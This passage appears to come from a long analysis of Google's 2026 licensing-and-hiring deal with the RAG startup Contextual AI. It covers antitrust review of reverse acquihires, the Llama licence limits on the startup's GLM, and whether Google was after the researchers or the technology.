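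| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $17 billion | Non-exclusive | Founder Jonathan Ross and several executives |
| Contextual AI, Google | May 2026 | $80 million to $100 million | Not known | Kiela and more than 20 researchers in total |

Contextual AI's payment was about 4% of Windsurf's or less. Google's deal with Hume AI, a startup whose models recognize emotion in voices, may be a closer match in team size. Google got non-exclusive rights to some of Hume's technology, and Hume's chief executive and around seven engineers moved to DeepMind. The Decoder called this "a covert takeover with extra steps". However, Google did not use licenses for every small team it wanted. In the same week, it bought Common Sense Machines, a startup with around twelve employees.

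Google also risks losing Kiela and his colleagues, because a license can't require them to stay. Shazeer, the best-known person in the Character.AI deal, was leaving Google again by June 2026, less than two years after his return. Google may keep its rights to Character.AI's technology, but it lost one of the people who had made the deal worth billions.

### Why US merger review did not apply

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act also requires companies to notify the government before closing large deals, so that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can investigate first. According to Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026), this requirement covers acquisitions of voting securities, assets, or interests in businesses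 that are not corporations, above certain value thresholds.

In an acquihire, the buyer acquires no shares. The startup's employees are free to change jobs and aren't assets it can sell, and a non-exclusive license leaves ownership of the technology with the startup. Companies have therefore generally treated these deals as outside the notification rules, and Babu and Cai state that such deals don't require a review.

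It is hard to tell whether licensing Contextual AI's technology, rather than buying the company, spared Google a review. Since February 2026 the main HSR threshold has been $133.9 million, so Google would generally not have had to file a notification even if it had bought the whole company for the reported $80 million to $100 million. But Contextual AI's investors might well have refused to sell at that price, and a purchase at anything close to the 2024 estimate would have been well above the threshold. The Windsurf and Character.AI deals were so much larger that outright purchases for the same money would have required a review.

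The Clayton Act also applies to acquisitions below the threshold, so they can still be illegal, but the government has to find out about them some other way.

### The regulators' objection

Regulators had been complaining about acquihires for months before the Contextual AI deal. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the practice "has become a big enough deal" for the agency to study closely. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), the FTC was looking at whether companies had to report such deals when they were large enough, and whether some unreported ones broke a rule against structuring a deal to escape notification. Ferguson thought a single rule for all acquihires was impossible but said the agency might issue guidance.

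In February several US senators wrote to both agencies that these deals were "de facto mergers". On March 18 Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Reuters that conduct apparently aimed at avoiding merger review was "more of a red flag" to him than a deal that had gone through it. He argued that companies with nothing to hide had little to lose from a review, since the department could end it early if it found no problem. Assefi declined to discuss particular companies, and he spoke two months before the news about Contextual AI.

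The next day, an FTC official was more explicit, saying that companies could violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act by failing to file for high-value deals in which they hire a rival's workers en masse (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). Babu and Cai's statement that these deals need no review reflects common practice, but the FTC does not fully accept it.

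Regulators worry mainly that a large company can remove a future competitor without buying it. FTC commissioner Mark Meador added that a company might hire skilled people mainly to keep them away from its rivals. The National Association of Attorneys General argues that existing law can deal with such cases, because courts applying the Clayton Act already have to predict how competition would develop. In *General Dynamics*, for example, the Supreme Court decided that a coal company's past production overstated its strength, since it had little uncommitted coal left to sell. A startup's low sales may instead understate its strength, because its people and research could make it a serious competitor later.

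That argument helps only if a court first accepts that an acquisition took place. Fridman (2026) argues in *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions* that reverse acquihires should count as acquisitions of assets, which would bring them under review. Such a rule would be difficult to define because it would have to distinguish hiring a team and licensing its software from hiring five engineers and separately buying a software license, which large companies do routinely.

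### The case for acquihires

The National Association of Attorneys General also lists reasons why such deals may be good for competition. A large company can bring a startup's technology to many more users, and engineers who change employers take useful knowledge with them. Founders and investors may be more willing to start risky companies if they know there are several ways to get their money out. An Nvidia spokesperson made roughly this argument about the Groq deal, saying it showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

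An acquihire can be better for customers than a purchase, because a startup that stays independent can keep serving them if it has enough money and staff left, while a buyer that owned the startup could close its product. The American Action Forum accepts that enforcement may be necessary but wants agencies to look at the facts of each case and the effect on consumers.

On those facts, the case against the Contextual AI deal looks fairly weak. Several other companies sold rerankers, parsers and complete RAG systems, and some customers built their own. Contextual AI was also more a customer and partner of Google Cloud than an obvious threat to it. But its platform let businesses choose between models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a strong independent supplier of that kind could have made it easier for them to switch away from Google. The public evidence isn't good enough to predict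 with any confidence whether Contextual AI would have become that strong, though the Clayton Act requires this sort of prediction.

### What regulators did afterward

The main known investigation concerns Nvidia's deal with Groq. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. The department had opened its inquiry shortly after the December announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal.

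Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* why such a case is hard to prove. The test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. The government would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though it wasn't one on paper. Nvidia can reply that Groq still exists and can license its chips to others. Stanciuc points out that both can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

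In June 2026, after Assefi's remark, Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took over direct oversight of the department's antitrust division, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. It is unclear whether Woodward shares Assefi's view of acquihires.

No US agency seems to have announced an investigation of the Contextual AI deal, and Google has continued to pursue similar deals despite the scrutiny. In August 2026 it was in talks to license technology non-exclusively and hire staff from Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported a proposed price of around $1.5 billion, at least 15 times what Google reportedly paid Contextual AI.

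### Contextual AI under Jay Chen

Jay Chen, who had been at Contextual AI for nearly two years, became its interim CEO before the deal was public. He announced the change on LinkedIn. The post's identification number, which encodes when it was created, corresponds to April 13, 2026, about five weeks before the press reports. By April 21, a page for a conference talk, Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, also listed him as interim CEO. The talk, with the head of the database company Neo4j, was about how businesses can ground language models in their own information, which was still Contextual AI's main pitch.

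May 19 is therefore the date of the news, but not necessarily of the agreement. Google and Contextual AI may have agreed on the terms by mid-April, or Kiela may have stepped down while they were still negotiating. Kiela was still making the company's case on a podcast in March.

It is also unclear where Singh went, because Babu and Cai name only Kiela among those who moved to DeepMind. Singh was the company's other founder and its chief technology officer, so his departure could have mattered nearly as much to the remaining business as Kiela's.

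The product team was to stay at Contextual AI under Chen, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. Its profile of the company, written after the deal, still describes the platform as an active product that customers pay for by usage. It lists Qualcomm and HSBC as customers but doesn't specify whether either signed or renewed a contract after Kiela left.

The number of people who stayed is not public. Contextual AI had roughly 50 employees in August 2024 and had planned to grow to 100. If its headcount at the time of the agreement was between those figures, it lost at least a fifth of its staff, and possibly two fifths or more.

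Contextual AI was probably in a better position to continue than a startup with no finished product. It had paying customers for its platform, and Agent Composer could already run on other companies' language models, so the company could benefit from better models without training a new one. Keeping its parser and reranker competitive was harder, because competitors were improving theirs quickly and the company had just lost many of the people who could have kept up. The license money could pay for replacements if the company kept enough of it, but researchers with this experience were expensive, and Google was also hiring them.

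## What Google DeepMind gained from the licence

No public document found so far lists what Contextual AI licensed to Google or says whether the licence is exclusive. Babu and Cai, like Bloomberg Law, refer only to the startup's "technology", which could mean anything from a single reranker to everything the company had built. It is still possible to work out what Contextual AI had to offer, how much of it Google could already use, and which parts a laboratory with its own models might want.

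### What Contextual AI could have licensed

The last column of this table is a judgment, since Google has not said what it wanted.

| Asset | Already public? | Did Google need a license? | Likely value to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM weights | No, customers used the model as a service | Yes, and probably one from Meta too | Low |
| Weights of the second reranker | Yes, for non-commercial use | Yes, to use them in a product | Moderate |
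| LMUnit weights | Yes | Probably, because of the models underneath | Low |
| Published methods, such as KTO and GRIT | Yes | No, unless someone had patented them | High, but already free |
| The platform's source code | Mostly not | Yes | Low |
| Training data and pipelines | Mostly not | Yes | Possibly high |
| Patents | None known | Only if there were any | Unknown |
| Unpublished know-how | No | Yes, for trade secrets | Probably the highest |

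The reranker is publicly available under a non-commercial license, so Google's researchers could study it, but Google couldn't build it into a paid cloud service. Anyone who shares an adapted version must do so on the same terms. Contextual AI's model card includes working code that puts the passage, the question and any instruction into one prompt and takes a relevance score from the model's output for the next token. In the card's example, the instruction is to prioritize recent medical research. A sentence about a 2024 study of exercise scores −2.30, and a general statement about the benefits of exercise scores −4.69. The card does not include the training data or training code, which would be more useful to a team building a similar reranker from Gemini, Google's family of models.

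Contextual AI was similarly selective with its data. It released test sets for the reranker and LMUnit but did not disclose what it used to train the GLM. Difficult questions from working engineers, with answers checked by specialists, would be valuable to almost any AI laboratory because they are hard to collect. Contextual AI may not have had the right to pass them on, though. Customers normally own their manuals and test logs, so a licence from Contextual AI alone would probably not have covered those documents.

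The source code was probably worth less to Google than to most other buyers. According to Google Cloud, Contextual AI ran its whole pipeline on Google's cloud and used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro to process incoming documents. Some of the software Google could have licensed was therefore designed to get good results from Google's own models.

None of the coverage of the deal mentions patents, and it is unclear whether Contextual AI had any. US patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so recent ones might not have been public in May 2026. Any patents on the original RAG work would most likely belong to Meta, where Kiela's team did the research.

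That leaves know-how, such as how the team stopped the GLM from inventing answers without making it refuse too many questions, or how RAG 2.0 passed a training signal through the search step. Contextual AI never published either. Researchers who change employers can take their general skills but not their old employer's trade secrets, and in practice the two are hard to separate. A licence that covered the secrets would have let Kiela's group continue its work at DeepMind without avoiding what it had learned since 2023.

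### Llama's license and the GLM

The GLM was the model Contextual AI promoted most heavily, but Google probably couldn't have used its weights without permission from Meta, a competitor. Contextual AI built the GLM on Llama, most likely Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company to request a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 3.1's release. Meta can refuse at its sole discretion, and until it agrees, the company has none of the rights that other users get.

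Llama 3.1 came out on July 23, 2024, so the threshold of 700 million users applies to a company's user numbers in June 2024. Google was far above it then, because Search and YouTube each had more than a billion users. Later growth doesn't count, so it makes no difference that the Gemini app has since passed 950 million monthly users, according to Google's Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The threshold also wouldn't affect a startup that grew past 700 million users after the release date.

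The rule goes back to Llama 2. Fortune (2023) noted that it seemed to put the model off-limits to a few of Meta's social media competitors, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same threshold, and so does the Llama 4 license, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. So it hardly matters that accounts differ on which version of Llama the GLM used.

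The one exception to this restriction is for a company that receives Llama, or a model derived from it, "as part of an integrated end user product". Google could therefore probably have used Contextual AI's finished platform with the GLM running inside it. The license doesn't define "integrated end user product", but a file of weights given to DeepMind's researchers for study and further training would be hard to describe as one.

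Contextual AI could not have solved this problem by itself. Of the two companies, Contextual AI owned the modifications it had made to Llama, and Meta still owned Llama. Suppose one of Llama's 70 billion parameters is 0.31 and the GLM's training raised it to 0.33. Contextual AI's contribution is the increase of 0.02, but nobody can run a model from such changes alone. Adding them to Gemini wouldn't work either, because Gemini's structure differs from Llama's, so a parameter in one model has no counterpart in the other.

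Google might instead have used the GLM as a teacher and trained Gemini on its answers. The original Llama 3 license prohibited using Llama's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped this ban in Llama 3.1 (Mitchell, 2024, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*), but the newer license requires any released model trained on Llama's output to have a name beginning with "Llama". Google would be very unlikely to have accepted that for Gemini. The same condition could cover any training data that Contextual AI had generated with Llama, so even the data may have been less useful to Google than it first appears.

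Meta may have given Google permission, or Google may never have wanted the GLM's weights. Neither company seems to have commented.

Meta's licence covers Llama and its output but not general ways of training a language model, so it does not cover the methods used to tune the GLM. LMUnit, which has Llama and Qwen versions, is good evidence that such methods work on other models. Contextual AI's *LMUnit qwen2.5 72b* reports that the Qwen version did better on four tests and the Llama version on three, with a largest gap of 2.3 points. Switching to Qwen would not have given Google usable weights, since IntuitionLabs puts the threshold in that model's licence at only 100 million monthly users. But a team that could get similar results from two unrelated models could probably do the same with Gemini. If it also made new training data without Llama, it would not need Meta's permission.

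### What Google already had

By May 2026 Google had its own version of most of what Contextual AI sold.

| Task | What Google had | What Contextual AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Working with long texts | Gemini models that accepted a million tokens or more | Search in collections too large for that |
| Finding public facts | Gemini answers grounded in Google Search | Little |
| Searching a customer's files | File Search for developers and Vertex AI Search for larger companies | Experience with difficult technical documents |
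| Ordering the results | A ranking service on Google Cloud | Plain-language instructions about which sources to prefer |
| Checking an answer against passages | A grounding check on Google Cloud | LMUnit's tests of other qualities |

File Search, which Google added to its Gemini service for developers in November 2025, overlapped most directly with Contextual AI's basic product. It handles all the usual RAG steps for a developer's files, and Gemini writes answers with citations. A small company with ordinary questions had little reason to pay Contextual AI for the same service.

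Kiela made the case for his company by pointing to larger and more difficult document collections. TBPN Digest's *Contextual AI CEO Douwe Kiela on RAG 2.0* (2025) summarizes a July 2025 interview in which he argued that searching millions of documents takes a cascade of models, not just a long context window. Google had little need to learn this from him, because its search engine has worked in stages for decades.

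DeepMind was also working on a way to do without part of the startup's pipeline. In an April 2026 talk, *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, DeepMind's vice president of research, Hadsell (2026), presented work on embeddings that can retrieve across different media. Notes on the talk in digifella's *Google DeepMind's Frontier AI Research* (2026) describe Gemini Embeddings 2, which places text, images, video, audio and page layout in a single embedding space. Hadsell compared the idea to brain cells that respond to one person, whether the cue is a photograph or a name.

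Contextual AI's parser turned a page into text before the system searched it. With the newer approach, a system can embed an image of the page directly and skip that step, which is described in the notes as "lossy". In the pump example, this would stop a parser from misreading 60 Nm as 80 and putting the wrong number into the index, but the generator could still make the same mistake when reading the image. Parsing was not obsolete, because many customers would still want text that their own software could search, but a laboratory moving towards the newer approach had less reason to pay for a parser.

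Groundedness was a more promising area for the startup's work, though Google had a long record here too. Google Research (2025) dates its research on factual accuracy in language models to 2021. That research includes work on whether the passages a RAG system retrieves are sufficient to answer the question. Google Research also reports state-of-the-art overall results for Gemini 3 on the FACTS tests, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor on the grounding test, the one closest to Contextual AI's work.

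LMUnit's training methods could have been useful for similar reasons. Laboratories now rely heavily on automatic scores to train models, and a scorer that can judge one quality at a time gives them more control over what they reward. Rajan Vivek, a researcher at Contextual AI, told Google Cloud that the team liked Llama largely because it was easy to fine-tune into such models. The experience of building them may have been more useful to DeepMind than LMUnit's weights, whose published comparisons were mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

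If Google wanted any component as it stood, the instruction-following reranker is the most likely one. Google could have combined it with its own search products. But Google was already offering the reranker to cloud customers through its Model Garden, so it didn't need to hire the researchers for that.

### Kiela and his team at DeepMind

Kiela's title at DeepMind is research scientist director, which suggests that he leads researchers rather than runs a product, but Google has not described his work. It is not known whether the others who moved from Contextual AI still work together or joined existing teams.

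By early December 2026, neither Google nor the researchers seem to have publicly linked any paper, model or product to the group. This is only weak evidence about the group's usefulness, because little more than six months had passed since the news of the deal and hundreds of people work on a model like Gemini. Google could be using a better method from the group for keeping answers faithful to their sources without outsiders knowing who developed it. Any improvement in Gemini's faithfulness to sources during that time could also have come from Google's existing teams.

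The group also arrived at an unsettled time. Google had planned to make Gemini 3.5 Pro generally available in June, but in August Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that the model was months behind schedule. Several leading researchers had left for competitors, and some employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement that allowed the US military to use Google's technology. On August 5 Google announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. DeepMind's priorities may have changed after Kiela joined, although nothing public indicates that his role did.

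### Did Google want the people or the technology?

The evidence suggests that Google mainly wanted the people. Contextual AI's best-known methods were free to use, Google had its own version of most of the products, and Llama's license limited what Google could do with the GLM. Google hired researchers, while the product team was to stay with Contextual AI, according to AI Engineer's *Forget RAG Pipelines*. If Google had wanted to take over a working platform, it would probably have wanted some of the engineers who ran it.

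The reported payment was at most about $4 million to $5 million per researcher. Google and its competitors were paying a great deal for experienced AI researchers, so the sum is plausible as the cost of recruiting a whole team. However, the payment went to Contextual AI and doesn't show what Google paid the researchers.

This view makes it harder to explain why Google paid for a licence. Most of Contextual AI's staff worked in California, where employers generally can't prevent people from joining a competitor. Google could have made each researcher an offer and paid Contextual AI nothing, so it may have paid because it wanted the technology.

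A licence would justify a substantial payment even if DeepMind never ran Contextual AI's code. Such a licence reduces the risk of a lawsuit over trade secrets, and it gives a startup's board and investors a reason to cooperate when a competitor wants to hire more than 20 people at once. Kiela also had obligations to Contextual AI's investors and might not have been willing to leave them with nothing.

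Google may well have wanted some of the technology too. The most likely candidates are the unpublished training methods and data, because they could shorten work that DeepMind would otherwise have to repeat. They are also the hardest parts to use without the people who made them. A new team could spend months working out why a dataset was filtered in a particular way, while the person who filtered it could explain it in an afternoon. So even if Google wanted the methods, it had a good reason to hire the people who developed them. A Google product that used the startup's reranker, or a paper that applied RAG 2.0 to Gemini, would be evidence that the technology mattered more than it now appears.

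### Shazeer's departure and what a license can keep

Google's experience with Noam Shazeer shows the risk of paying mainly for people. Shazeer helped build LaMDA, Google's early chatbot system, and left in 2021, frustrated that the company was slow to turn it into a product. Google brought him back in August 2024 through the Character.AI deal, from which he is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini. In June 2026 he announced he was going to OpenAI. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the structure of proteins, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% after the two announcements, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

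Neither man explained his decision publicly. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason and reported that current and former employees described Google as bureaucratic and risk-averse. Google had tried to keep its best researchers by giving them stock options they could cash in sooner than usual. Kiela's group may have received something similar, but once such options have paid out, they are a much weaker incentive to stay.

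If Kiela left in the same way, Google might keep its rights to Contextual AI's technology, depending on how long the licence lasts. It would still have any code, data and weights it had received, and other DeepMind researchers would have had time to learn from his team. But this kind of software becomes outdated quickly, as the GLM's short-lived lead on the grounding test showed. Without people who could keep improving the technology, the licence would be worth much less to Google after a few years.
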